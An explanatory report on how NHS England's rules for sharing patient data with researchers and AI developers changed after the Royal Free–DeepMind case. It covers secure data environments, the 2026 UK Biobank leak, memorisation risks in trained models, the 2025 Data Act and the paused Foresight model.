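The Royal Free sent DeepMind a copy of its records in 2015, and after that the trust could control the data only through its contract. Between 2018 and 2026 the NHS moved towards supervised access, in which researchers log in to a system that the record-holder controls, analyse the data there, and take away only their results. Over the same period, Parliament made data protection law more favourable to research by companies.

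The Royal Free case had a documented influence on the early changes. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence discussed the case in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* and wrote that there "must be no repeat of the controversy". The committee asked NHS bodies to publish, by the end of that year, a framework for sharing data. Later reforms had more immediate causes, including a failed attempt to collect GP records in 2021 and a leak of research data in 2026.

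### The opt-out and the principles for commercial deals

The NHS in England introduced the national data opt-out on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. Patients can opt out with a single choice, online or by phone, and health bodies must then leave them out when sharing confidential information for research or planning. Dame Fiona Caldicott proposed the opt-out in a review that the Health Secretary had commissioned in September 2015, before the public knew about DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free, so that case did not cause the reform.

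The opt-out does not cover a patient's own care, uses the patient has agreed to, disclosures the law requires, or data that the NHS treats as anonymised. In practice it applies mostly when an organisation relies on section 251 support. An AI developer working on coded records may therefore be using the records of people who opted out. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says patients' choices are "being worked around rather than honoured".

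The opt-out would probably not have helped the Royal Free's patients either, because the trust classed the transfer as direct care. If the trust had obtained section 251 support instead, it would normally have had to remove anyone who had opted out. The opt-out's protection therefore depends on how a hospital classifies its use of patient data.

The health department published a voluntary code of conduct for companies on data-driven technology in September 2018 and revised it in February 2019. The department asked developers to explain what their product was for, use no more data than they needed, be open about how their algorithm worked and decide on their commercial strategy.

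In July 2019 the department set out five principles for NHS bodies making deals over data:

- the deal must aim to improve patients' care or the running of the NHS;
- the terms must be fair to the organisation and to the NHS as a whole;
- no company may have exclusive rights to raw data;
- the organisation must be open about the deal;
- the deal must comply with the law and with national security standards.

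The department addressed these principles to NHS boards, so a company would break no rule by accepting a one-sided deal. The Royal Free's 2015 agreement would have failed on openness. It is harder to say whether its terms were fair, because nobody had put a price on what DeepMind gained by developing its app inside a working hospital.

### From the GP collection to secure data environments

In May 2021 NHS Digital announced that it would collect GP records from across England for planning and research, starting on 1 July. The records would cover diagnoses, symptoms, test results and medicines, including those for mental and sexual health. NHS Digital planned to replace NHS numbers, dates of birth and postcodes with codes, but to keep the ability to reverse them.

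Patients had about six weeks to opt out, and many first heard of the plan from the press, as had happened with care.data. Doctors' organisations and campaigners objected, and more than a million people registered an opt-out that summer. Ministers first delayed the start until September and then, on 19 July, dropped the date. They promised not to begin the collection until patients could have uploaded data deleted, the public knew about the plan, and researchers could work in a trusted research environment (another name for a secure data environment). The 2021 collection never took place.

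Ben Goldacre, an Oxford doctor and researcher, set out the technical case for such environments in *Better, broader, safer*, his April 2022 review for the government. During the pandemic, his team had built a system that let researchers analyse GP records without extracting them. Goldacre argued that removing names from detailed records gives patients poor protection. Suppose a man knows that a colleague had a baby in March 2016 and broke her ankle in July 2019. Those two facts might be enough for him to find her in a file of coded records and read the rest of her history. Each extra copy of the file gives more people the chance to do this. Goldacre recommended a small number of shared environments where the NHS could see what every researcher did.

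The health department adopted this approach in guidelines published in September 2022, which made secure data environments the default route to NHS data for research and planning. "Default" left room for exceptions. The guidelines draw on the Five Safes, a checklist that the Office for National Statistics developed. In an account of its own rules, UK Biobank (2026) dates the first version, which had only four "safes", to 2003. The five checks are:

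- **Safe data:** has the record-holder removed identifying details?
- **Safe projects:** is the work in the public interest?
- **Safe people:** has someone vetted and trained the researchers?
- **Safe settings:** does the analysis happen on a system that the record-holder controls?
- **Safe outputs:** has someone checked that the results do not reveal individuals?

DeepMind's 2015 transfer would have failed the checklist's data test, because the records identified patients, and its settings test, because DeepMind ran the servers. But the checklist applies to research and planning, so a hospital can still send identifiable records to a supplier that runs a clinical system on its behalf, which is how the Royal Free described Streams. This lets the supplier hold the records outside a secure data environment.

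### One application, from request to register

Suppose a company wants to train a model to predict kidney injury from hospital records across England. NHS England holds those records, and the company would go through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Does it bind the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The company tells NHS England which records it wants, why, and on what legal basis | Yes. The law allows release only for purposes such as health care or promoting health |
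| Outside approval | An ethics committee reviews research; the company also needs section 251 support if it wants confidential records without consent | Yes, where the project needs it |
| Advisory Group for Data | The group reviews the request and publishes minutes of its advice | No. NHS England makes the decision |
| Agreement | The company signs a contract that names the purpose, the data and the users | Yes. NHS England can audit the company or end its access |
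| Workspace | Approved users analyse coded records in NHS England's secure data environment | Yes. The system itself limits what they can do |
| Output check | Staff inspect each file before it leaves | Yes. A file that fails stays inside |
| Public register | NHS England publishes the agreement's details | No, but outsiders can see who has access and why |

Like the National Data Guardian, the Advisory Group for Data can object but cannot stop NHS England from going ahead. Its predecessor, which advised NHS Digital until 2023, had only independent members, but the current group also includes NHS England staff.

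If NHS England ends an agreement, it can close the company's account in the workspace, leaving the company with only the results it has already taken out. By contrast, the Royal Free would have had to ask DeepMind to return or delete 1.6 million records and trust that it had done so.

Applicants complain mainly about delay. Andrew Morris, director of Health Data Research UK, the national institute for health data science, told the House of Lords in April 2026 that getting access takes "18 months, two years, three years" (Science and Technology Committee, *Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). Baroness Willis said that access to some large datasets could take up to 18 months, half of a typical three-year research grant. These are estimates by people who want faster access, and they cover many record-holders besides NHS England.

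Morris said that British researchers and companies were going to the United States for data instead. He cited the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that had put the records of 14 million patients, without identifying details, on a protected Google cloud. He said the group had cut the wait for data from 18 months to 18 hours. One hospital group can decide how to share its own records, whereas a British researcher may need agreement from many separate data controllers. He also argued that access had gone "backwards considerably" since the pandemic, when emergency rules encouraged those controllers to share records for a common purpose.

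Refusals are harder to count than delays because the public register lists only the agreements NHS England has granted, not the requests it turned down or applicants abandoned. Even if the number of refusals were known to be low, readers could conclude little from it if applicants tend to abandon weak applications during redrafting.

### How data left UK Biobank in 2026

UK Biobank is a charity that has followed the health of 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. It is not part of the NHS, but it holds linked NHS records. Its volunteers agreed to let universities and companies around the world use their data. In April 2026, an incident at UK Biobank showed the risk of running a controlled system without an output check.

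From 2012 researchers could download coded copies of UK Biobank's data, and by mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had done so. UK Biobank then moved almost everyone onto an online platform, and in August 2024 it finished marking its own data files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download results, because journals require them, and nobody checked whether the results files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible for the leak altered its data on the platform and exported the altered version, which the system did not recognise as protected.

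On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants. Staff posed as buyers and obtained screenshots from the seller that they could match to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital.

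According to the hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account about a temporary employee. The third case is still partly unexplained. Codes in the seller's screenshot belonged to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller came from a different project in Shanghai. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on the institutions' own explanations and had little chance to verify them.

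Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The records did not contain names, addresses or NHS numbers. UK Biobank also said it knew of no case in which someone had identified a participant without the participant's help, but the committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk of re-identification. It recommended commissioning research that takes account of newer AI models, naming Anthropic's Claude and Mythos.

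UK Biobank had already agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 that researchers would not get GP records through its platform until the platform had an output check. On 12 February 2026, two months before the leak came to light, it invited bids to build part of the system in its *“Airlock” Output Checking System* (2026). It wanted an automated checker because manual checks on its scale would need more than 80 full-time staff. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reported that the government approved researchers' access to coded GP records on 17 February, with NHS England legally responsible for the data. In March, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as running "seemingly without output checking".

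The Oversight Committee reported on 1 June 2026 and made nine recommendations. It criticised UK Biobank for taking too long to inform its board and participants, and called for a dedicated security team and a system to block further exports. It also drew attention to copies that researchers had downloaded before UK Biobank restricted downloads in 2024. UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted theirs. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects were still entitled to hold downloaded data until their contracts ended. The output check will not affect these copies, which may be a larger risk than the three listings. An independent adviser to the committee noted that UK Biobank's monitoring had missed the listings and that it might never have known about them without the anonymous email.

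UK Biobank banned the hospitals it linked to the three listings. At the government's request, it also closed the platform to all researchers on 23 April, the day a minister told the House of Commons about the listings. The ICO asked UK Biobank for information, and the ICO's criminal investigators separately examined whether a third party had committed an offence by obtaining or disclosing the data unlawfully. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

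In the summer, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, promised researchers a phased reopening of the platform from September (*UKB-RAP*, 2026). Researchers would not be able to download anything at first. A limited manual check of downloads would follow later in the year, and an automated one in early 2027. Institutions would regain access only after completing their training, annual reports and overdue deletions. The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October UK Biobank said an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, but it was still waiting for approval from the government and the NHS bodies that control the linked records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) said users would get an update on 16 December about the "staged reopening".

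The closure kept companies and universities off the platform for more than six months, even though the only breaches UK Biobank had confirmed came from a few hospitals. The ICO never interrupted DeepMind's access in this way. Some companies could keep using data they had already downloaded, but the closure showed how quickly a record-holder can stop access when the data is held on its own system.

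The government responded with guidance for all the bodies it funds that hold human genetic data. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, sets out expectations for deciding who may have access, including applicants from abroad. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance centres on the Five Safes framework.

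### Why a trained model is hard to check

Output checking works best on tables. Suppose a researcher wants to publish the number of patients with a kidney injury in one hospital. A checker might release these invented figures as follows:

| Age group | True number | Released number |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 3 | Withheld |
| 40–64 | 41 | 40 |
| 65 and over | 212 | 210 |
| Total | 256 | 250 |

The checker withholds the 3 because a neighbour might recognise one of so few people. The total has to change too, because anyone with the true total and the other two true figures could subtract to recover the 3. Following this logic, UK Biobank asks researchers to round to a multiple of at least five, suppress very small numbers and calculate totals from the altered figures. A trained checker can apply such rules to a table in minutes.

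A trained model has no equivalent of the cell with 3 in it. The model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts repeatedly to improve its predictions. A 4-gigabyte model with two bytes per weight has about 2 billion weights. A checker reading one weight per second nonstop would need 63 years and would learn nothing about any patient, because information from each record is spread across many weights and mixed with information from others.

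The checker can instead test the model with prompts, for example by giving it the first half of a patient's history to see whether it produces the rest. If it produces a real patient's unusual diagnosis, the model should not be released. If it does not, someone who knows more about the patient might still extract the record with better prompts. The Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records, and asked UK Biobank to speed up its work on the problem.

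Models can memorise information about individuals. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, including some that had appeared in only one document. Patient records could be exposed in the same way, because each is also a document that appears once.

Studies of medical models have also found memorization, to varying degrees. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) presents tests for models trained on coded hospital records. The tests have to distinguish memorized records from general medical knowledge. If a model predicts that a patient with diabetes takes insulin, it has learned how doctors treat diabetes. If it supplies the same patient's rare infection after seeing only a few unrelated test results, it has probably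 memorized that patient's record. The risk of extraction rises with the amount an attacker already knows. But an attacker who needs a dozen exact test results to extract one diagnosis already has much of the record, so ordinary patients may be in little danger. People with rare conditions are more exposed, since a few facts can identify them.

Generative models trained on scans have done worse. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), Dar and colleagues trained image generators on CT, MRI and X-ray datasets. On average, the models memorised more than a third of the training data, and about two-thirds of the images they produced were copies of real patients' scans. These results do not apply directly to a model that outputs only a risk score, because such a model has far fewer ways to reveal what it has memorised.

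Developers can reduce memorisation with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. The noise usually makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to drop most for patients with rare conditions, who are also most at risk from memorisation. The Oversight Committee listed differential privacy among the methods it wanted researchers to evaluate.

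medConfidential proposes keeping large models inside the secure environment. Researchers would train and test them there and take out what they had learned, for example that a drug works better for certain patients, in a form that others can read and challenge. The group contrasts this with exporting a "multi-gigabyte blob which may include patient data". Its approach would suit a university researcher who wants to publish a finding, but it would not suit a company whose product is the model. Hospitals could not use the model unless the company exported it or the NHS ran it on systems that it controlled. If the NHS ran the model itself, it could limit who questioned it and record the answers, though it would have to pay for computing and take on a larger role in running commercial software.

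Whether a developer may export its model determines whether it can be made to give up what it gained from patient records. A company that exports a model keeps the benefit of the records after its access ends, as with DeepMind's eye-scan research at Moorfields. If the model never leaves, the company loses the use of it when the agreement ends. The dispute over Foresight, a model trained on the records of 57 million people in England, has made the question of export urgent.

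### The 2025 Act and research by companies

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives companies a firmer basis for calling their work research. Since 5 February 2026 the UK GDPR has defined scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial. This can include developing and demonstrating technology. Three lawyers at Stephenson Harwood concluded in Privacy Laws & Business (2026) that the UK framework was becoming "cautiously more permissive".

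Several data protection rules are looser for research. An organisation that reuses data for a new purpose must normally show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, but the Act treats research as compatible if the organisation has proper safeguards. An organisation can keep data indefinitely if it uses the data only for research. It can also reuse information it collected directly from people without telling each of them, if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The ICO still expects it to publish what it would have told them and to assess the privacy risks.

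The ICO consulted on draft guidance from 27 February 2026, proposing four tests of whether work is scientific research:

1. It must aim to improve science or technology for the whole field, as well as for the company.
2. It must follow a planned, documented and ethical method.
3. It must address a real scientific or technical uncertainty, as opposed to a commercial one.
4. It must produce knowledge that others can use, though the company need not publish it.

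Streams would probably have failed the third test because it applied a published NHS formula. DeepMind's later attempt to predict kidney injury before it happened would have passed easily. A company training a new model on hospital records could also pass it fairly easily, but might find the fourth test harder if it kept the model and its methods secret. The draft does not make clear how much the company would have to share.

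The new definition does not give companies a right to any records, and they still need a lawful ground for processing, usually legitimate interests. Under the Act's research safeguards, an organisation may use personal data only if it could not do the research without it, and must not cause substantial damage or distress. Except in approved medical research, it must not use the data to make decisions about the people concerned. The ICO recommends trusted research environments and the Five Safes, but the Act does not require them.

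The duty of confidentiality also remains, though the Health Bill could weaken it for the single patient record. By itself, the 2025 Act mainly helps AI developers by making it easier under data protection law to reuse records they have already obtained lawfully.

Draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board adopted in April 2026 propose stricter tests. Research would have to be independent, transparent and open to verification, and aim to add to society's knowledge. The Board would not let an organisation store data for unspecified future research, whereas the UK would allow this with safeguards. A developer working in both places may therefore have to justify the same project under both sets of rules.

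### The Health Data Research Service

The government wants to speed up approved access to patient data without going back to sending out copies. It plans to do this through the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), a government-owned company covering the whole UK, which the Prime Minister announced in April 2025. The announcement followed a review by Cathie Sudlow, then chief scientist at Health Data Research UK, which found the existing system slow and fragmented. According to the OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026), researchers will apply through a "single front door" for linked GP, hospital, prescribing, genetic and imaging data, then use it in a national network of secure data environments. In the Lords hearing, Lord Patel put the government's investment at £600 million.

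Applicants may now have to satisfy several organisations for one project, so a single application could save a lot of time. But the service cannot order every record-holder to take part. Morris told peers that the UK has thousands of health data controllers and that their willingness to join would be one measure of success. In his preferred design, which he compared to power stations on a grid, each organisation would keep its own records and follow common standards. He hoped to see results in 12 to 18 months.

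On 6 December 2026 the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) announced £7.2 million for eleven projects. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) describes one, led by University College London, that will link 750,000 NHS heart scans to patients' wider records. Great Ormond Street Hospital will lead a project comparing children's treatment across 14 hospitals, and Leeds Teaching Hospitals will combine tissue from 1,500 bowel cancer cases with clinical and genetic data. Another 43 projects will improve the underlying technology. The service says researchers will work in secure environments and still need approval. These first projects mainly test whether hospitals can connect their data, and a company wanting to train a general-purpose model would gain little from them directly.

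Companies will also want to know what access will cost them. Morris said the NHS could take its return as money, shares, royalties, early use of a new product or a lower price. He wanted patients to benefit first, the NHS and society second, and the Treasury third. Lord Ranger told the hearing that a minister had recently spoken of using the data "for the benefit of the Treasury coffers". Morris warned that access to datasets would become vital to the value of AI foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many tasks. He said policymakers still had to work out how to get "fair trade rather than free trade".

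The 2019 principles require fair terms but do not set a price, and a hospital negotiating alone with a large technology company is likely to know less than the company about what its records are worth. A national service could compare deals and refuse poor ones for the whole NHS. But it will also be under pressure to attract companies and show results quickly because, as medConfidential points out, it has funding for only five years.

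## Foresight, the AI model trained on 57 million people's records

In May 2025 researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London announced that they were training a generative AI model called Foresight on the coded records of about 57 million people in England. They trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment, and neither the records nor the model left it. NHS England still paused the project about three weeks later, on 29 May, after GPs' representatives objected that the NHS had collected some of the records for Covid-19 research and that they had not known the records were being used to train an AI model.

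### How Foresight makes a prediction

The models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word in a text, and Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's record. Ellershaw (2025), in *Foresight*, a set of slides by one of the UCL researchers, outlines the method:

1. Software turns each patient's history into a sequence of codes in date order. Most codes stand for a diagnosis, an operation or a medicine. Others give fixed details such as sex, or mark the patient's age and the year.
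2. During training, the model reads part of a sequence and gives every possible next code a probability. The training process then adjusts the model's weights so that the code that really came next becomes more likely.
3. To make a forecast, the model chooses a likely next code, adds it to the sequence and predicts again, until it has simulated, say, a year of the patient's life.
4. It repeats the simulation many times. The share of simulated futures that include an event is the patient's estimated risk.

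Suppose a 62-year-old woman has diabetes and caught Covid-19 in 2021. If the model simulates a year of her life 1,000 times and 80 of those simulations include a heart attack, it puts her risk at 8%. The same simulations also give her risk of a stroke or a hospital admission. Most medical risk calculators predict only one outcome, and HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register, criticises models other researchers built during the pandemic for being so narrow.

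### The hospital version and the national version

Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2022), in *Foresight*, trained the first version of the model on doctors' notes from King's College Hospital, the South London and Maudsley mental health trust, and an American intensive-care database. Software picked out the medical terms in the notes and converted them into codes. The researchers dropped any code that appeared fewer than 100 times, because a rare condition could identify a patient.

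The researchers tested the model by asking for ten predictions of a patient's next diagnosis. At least one was correct 68% of the time at King's, 76% at the mental health trust and 88% in the American data. The model predicted recurring conditions much better than new ones. Five clinicians read 34 invented patient histories and judged 97% of the model's top predictions relevant. The researchers warned against using it to guide treatment, because it had learned from past medical practice, which may differ from current guidelines. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the work in 2024.

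The national version used data that the NHS had already coded, so it covered far more people in less detail. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data did not include doctors' notes, blood results or scans.

| | Hospital version (2022) | National version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 811,336 | About 57 million |
| Events | About 71 million | About 8 billion (Ellershaw) or over 10 billion (NHS England) |
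| Years | 1999 to January 2021 at King's | November 2018 to December 2023 |
| Sources | Doctors' notes from three datasets | Eight coded datasets, including GP records, hospital admissions and vaccinations |
| Design | GPT-2, from OpenAI | Llama, from Meta |
| Published accuracy | Yes | No |

The national figures vary between accounts. *Foresight-SDE*, an earlier poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gave 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The team may have counted at different stages of cleaning the data.

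Training took four days on eight graphics chips, or 768 chip-hours, which would cost about £1,500 at an assumed £2 per chip-hour. The team also had to set up the first cluster of such chips in NHS England's environment, with help from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the software company Databricks. Even so, the computing was cheap compared with the value of the records, which no company could have bought.

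The researchers planned to test the model's predictions of each patient's risk of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a Covid-19 infection and over the whole of 2023. They would compare these predictions with those of a much simpler statistical method, and check whether the model worked equally well for people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. They had only begun this evaluation when NHS England stopped them.

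### What Meta supplied

Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* for *The Observer*, described Foresight as using Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The news site DESIblitz also reported this, and added that the hospital version had used OpenAI's GPT-3. But the hospital researchers' own paper describes a model based on the design of the older GPT-2.

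Llama's role was also smaller than these reports suggest. According to Ellershaw, the team used Llama's architecture, the published design for how the model's parts connect, but began with random weights, so Foresight contains nothing that Meta's models had learned. Foresight has 243 million weights, while Meta's smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion.

Meta needed no permission from the NHS, because it only published a design that the researchers chose to use. It is not on NHS England's list of partners and received no patient data. Even AWS and Databricks, which were partners, could not see the data, the model or its outputs, according to NHS England. Ellershaw adds that the two companies had no influence over the research questions.

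The records would not have added much to the volume of Meta's training data either. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, the units of text that such models process. If each medical event counts as one token, five years of records for almost everyone in England come to about 0.4% of that.

### The pandemic agreement

In 2020 the NHS began a collection called GP Data for Pandemic Planning and Research, which it could use only for purposes related to Covid-19. *Mental disorders, mortality following myocardial infarction*, a study that used the data, reports that the collection covers 98% of GP practices in England and includes everyone who was registered with one or had died since November 2019. Because GP records follow patients when they move, the data can cover a person's whole medical history.

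Foresight's training data excluded patients who had told their GP not to share their records. The NHS did not apply the separate national data opt-out, and even medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic work. If Foresight was not really pandemic work, the exemption from the opt-out would not have covered it.

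University researchers got access to the data through an umbrella agreement. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) applied for it through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, and the agreement eventually named 16 universities, including UCL and King's, as data controllers. NHS Digital signed it before merging with NHS England in 2023.

Baroness Merron, a health minister, told the House of Lords on 20 June 2025 that each project needed the agreement of the consortium's own oversight board and, separately, of the NHS representative on that board (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). The board had to keep a list of projects and report to the NHS every quarter. On 30 June, she confirmed that the NHS's independent advisers had not reviewed any individual project, and she listed 71 projects, including Foresight (Parallel Parliament, *Medical Records*, 2025).

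| Body | What it considered | When |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Digital's independent advisers on data releases | The umbrella agreement | Eight times, 2020–2022 |
| Profession Advisory Group, which represents GPs | The umbrella agreement | June 2020 and July 2021 |
| Consortium's board, with an NHS representative | Each project, including Foresight | Before the project began |
| Advisory Group for Data, NHS England's current advisers | An amendment to the agreement, after NHS England had approved it | February 2024 |

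An umbrella agreement made sense in 2020, because having advisers review every study of Covid-19 and heart disease separately would have made some answers too late to be useful. The NHS representative could also block any project, so the universities were not acting alone.

The weak point was that the reviews were several years old when researchers used the agreement for something very different. When GPs' representatives last considered it, in July 2021, the programme covered heart disease and Covid-19. The Foresight project began in 2023. Under NHS England's published process, as quoted by medConfidential, the Profession Advisory Group also reviews any application that includes GP data. NHS England could reply that the application was the umbrella agreement, which the group had reviewed. That reading fits the wording, but it left GPs with no say over a use they could not have foreseen.

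medConfidential also objected that NHS England's register listed the agreement as allowing no sub-licensing, so the consortium should not have been letting people in. This argument is weaker. The minister said that the agreement let its controllers approve projects, and both of Foresight's lead applicants worked at universities on the list.

### The launch, the objection and the pause

The research centres published their announcement on 7 May 2025, with support from ministers and NHS England. In NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, Chris Tomlinson of UCL, who led the project, argued that a model has to see every kind of patient during training to work for all of them, and that smaller datasets often leave out minority groups and people with rare diseases. The team hoped the NHS could use the model's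 forecasts to find high-risk groups and treat them earlier. Members of the public had helped to approve and shape the research. According to the announcement, the model was restricted to Covid-related research for the time being.

NHS England's advisers heard about Foresight eight days later, on 15 May. The minutes of their meeting, in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), record an update under "any other business". Officials told the group that this use of data was "novel" and that NHS England was looking at the governance of such projects. If the use was novel, NHS England had a good reason to ask for advice before the training started.

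On 29 May a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. In Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), David Wrigley of the BMA said that GPs had not known about the use of the data and could not tell whether NHS England had followed the correct process. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, pointed out in a statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs are themselves data controllers for their patients' records. They had handed over the data for one purpose and would have to answer patients' questions about its use for another.

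NHS England agreed to the pause the same day, and its data protection officer began a review. A spokesperson defended the project, telling Digital Health News that GPs' representatives had reviewed the agreement, that only approved researchers could use the environment, and that NHS staff checked all results before release. These safeguards dealt with the risk of a leak, but the GPs had asked whether the researchers should have had the records for this purpose.

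NHS England also ended the arrangement that had allowed Foresight to go ahead. On 5 June it told the advisory group that the consortium could start no new projects under the agreement, and that it would bring the last few proposals to the group for advice.

### Whether Foresight was Covid-19 research

On 12 June the group considered eight proposals from the consortium, mainly to decide whether Covid-19 was central enough to each. According to NHS England's minutes, the group supported four, including a study of how people with an irregular heartbeat used the NHS before and after the pandemic. It did not support the other four, including one on emergency visits for dental problems. Most members thought parts of that proposal had too little to do with Covid-19.

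medConfidential told the ICO that the group had rejected "the majority" of projects that HDR UK had already approved. In fact the group rejected half of them, and the 5 June minutes say that the consortium was still reviewing the proposals. The result still suggests that some researchers in the consortium had a looser idea of Covid-19 research than NHS England's advisers did.

Foresight was not among the eight, so nobody knows what the group would have decided. Its defenders could point to its full title, which describes modelling patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and to its planned tests of illness after infection. The pandemic also affected people who never caught the virus, for example by delaying their treatment, so a forecast of heart attacks in 2023 could count as research on the pandemic's indirect effects.

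This argument is too broad, because almost any study of health in England after 2020 would qualify. Ellershaw's slides also list three aims for the project, and only the second concerns Covid-19. The first was to show that the NHS could train AI models on national data, and the third was to encourage debate about how the NHS should use its data to improve care for all patients. If the advisory group had applied the standard it used on 12 June, it would probably have asked for changes.

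The group raised two concerns about AI models in general. It wanted NHS England to know how people would use a model's outputs after a project ended. It also warned that the training data would not be readily available once the programme closed, so other scientists might be unable to repeat the work.

### The complaints to the ICO

The BMA complained to the ICO, according to medConfidential, which sent its own 11-page complaint on 6 July 2025. In that complaint, medConfidential argued that patients could not have learned about Foresight from NHS England's register, which listed the umbrella agreement but not the projects under it. It also argued that the records were still personal data, because the dates of events such as births could identify a patient. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had called the records "anonymised".

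medConfidential's most important claim was that HDR UK had acted as a data controller and so needed its own lawful ground. NHS England had meanwhile treated its own data protection officer's review as the first step, and medConfidential complained that this amounted to NHS England investigating itself.

The ICO has said little in public about Foresight. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its log of information requests, records a request for its correspondence with NHS England about the project, part of which it withheld in September 2025. The public account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, a fierce critic of HDR UK. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO accepted HDR UK's statement that it had made no decisions about access. The ICO found that NHS England was the controller, so the complaint against HDR UK fell away. medConfidential adds that the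 ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that it was Covid-19 research. medConfidential mentions no penalty.

The finding about HDR UK fits the minister's account, because a project could not go ahead without the NHS representative's approval. It fits less well with the agreement, which named 16 universities as controllers. As with the Royal Free and DeepMind, the regulator seems to have held the NHS body responsible rather than the organisation that ran the project. Here the NHS body had more control than the Royal Free did, because it owned the system that held the data.

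### The 2026 preprint and the new direction

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, which medConfidential quotes at length. By the time of the pause, the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to measure their accuracy. It had not yet asked NHS England to release any of the results from the environment, so the researchers could describe their method but not say how well it worked.

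medConfidential uses this against the 2025 publicity. NHS England's case study said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", when nobody outside the research team could have checked a single result. The criticism is fair, although the case study did add that the model was still in development. The preprint also supports the researchers' claim to have respected the environment's rules, since they had not taken anything out.

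The group argues that the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the ICO, because it gives an HDR UK address for data access requests and credits a senior HDR UK scientist with having "coordinated approvals". Both details are weak evidence, since an organisation can receive applications and organise meetings without making the final decision, which is how the minister had described the arrangement. The group's case would be stronger if the NHS representative had simply approved whatever the board put forward, but nobody has published the board's records.

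The preprint calls for "transparent governance" and public engagement before anyone uses such a model in care, and the researchers' critics agree.

The Covid-19 restriction has since loosened. According to medConfidential, a new direction (a formal instruction from the Health Secretary to NHS England) authorised other uses of the pandemic GP data in 2026. UK Biobank and other research bodies had lobbied for this for years. The direction is probably the legal basis for the government's February 2026 decision to let researchers use the GP records of UK Biobank's volunteers.

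The direction may not help Foresight, because the policy ministers had announced was for studies whose participants had agreed to share their records, and the 57 million people in Foresight's data had not been asked. medConfidential nevertheless regards the direction as a broken promise, because GPs and patients had been told that the collection was for Covid-19 only. It would prefer a simple rule that lets researchers use everyone's data except that of people who have opted out. It estimates that this would exclude 2–5% of patients.

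NHS England had already been more open about another system. OpenSAFELY, the platform that Ben Goldacre's team built during the pandemic, was also limited to Covid-19 research at first. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England wrote to GP practices in May 2025 to say that the platform would expand to other research. GPs therefore heard about that change before it took effect, whereas they learned about Foresight after its training had started.

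### Reprimands before fines

Even if the ICO had found a serious breach by NHS England, a large fine would have been unlikely. In June 2022 the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, announced that the ICO would rely more on reprimands when public bodies broke the law, and keep fines for the worst cases. A reprimand is a formal criticism that the ICO usually publishes, and it costs the organisation nothing directly. Edwards began the policy as a two-year trial, and in December 2024 the ICO decided to continue it.

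The ICO also reduced the fines it did impose. The Tavistock and Portman NHS Foundation Trust, whose staff had revealed gender clinic patients' email addresses to other patients, paid £78,400 instead of £784,800. In 2024 the Police Service of Northern Ireland paid £750,000 for publishing details of its entire workforce. The ICO said it would otherwise have fined the force £5.6 million.

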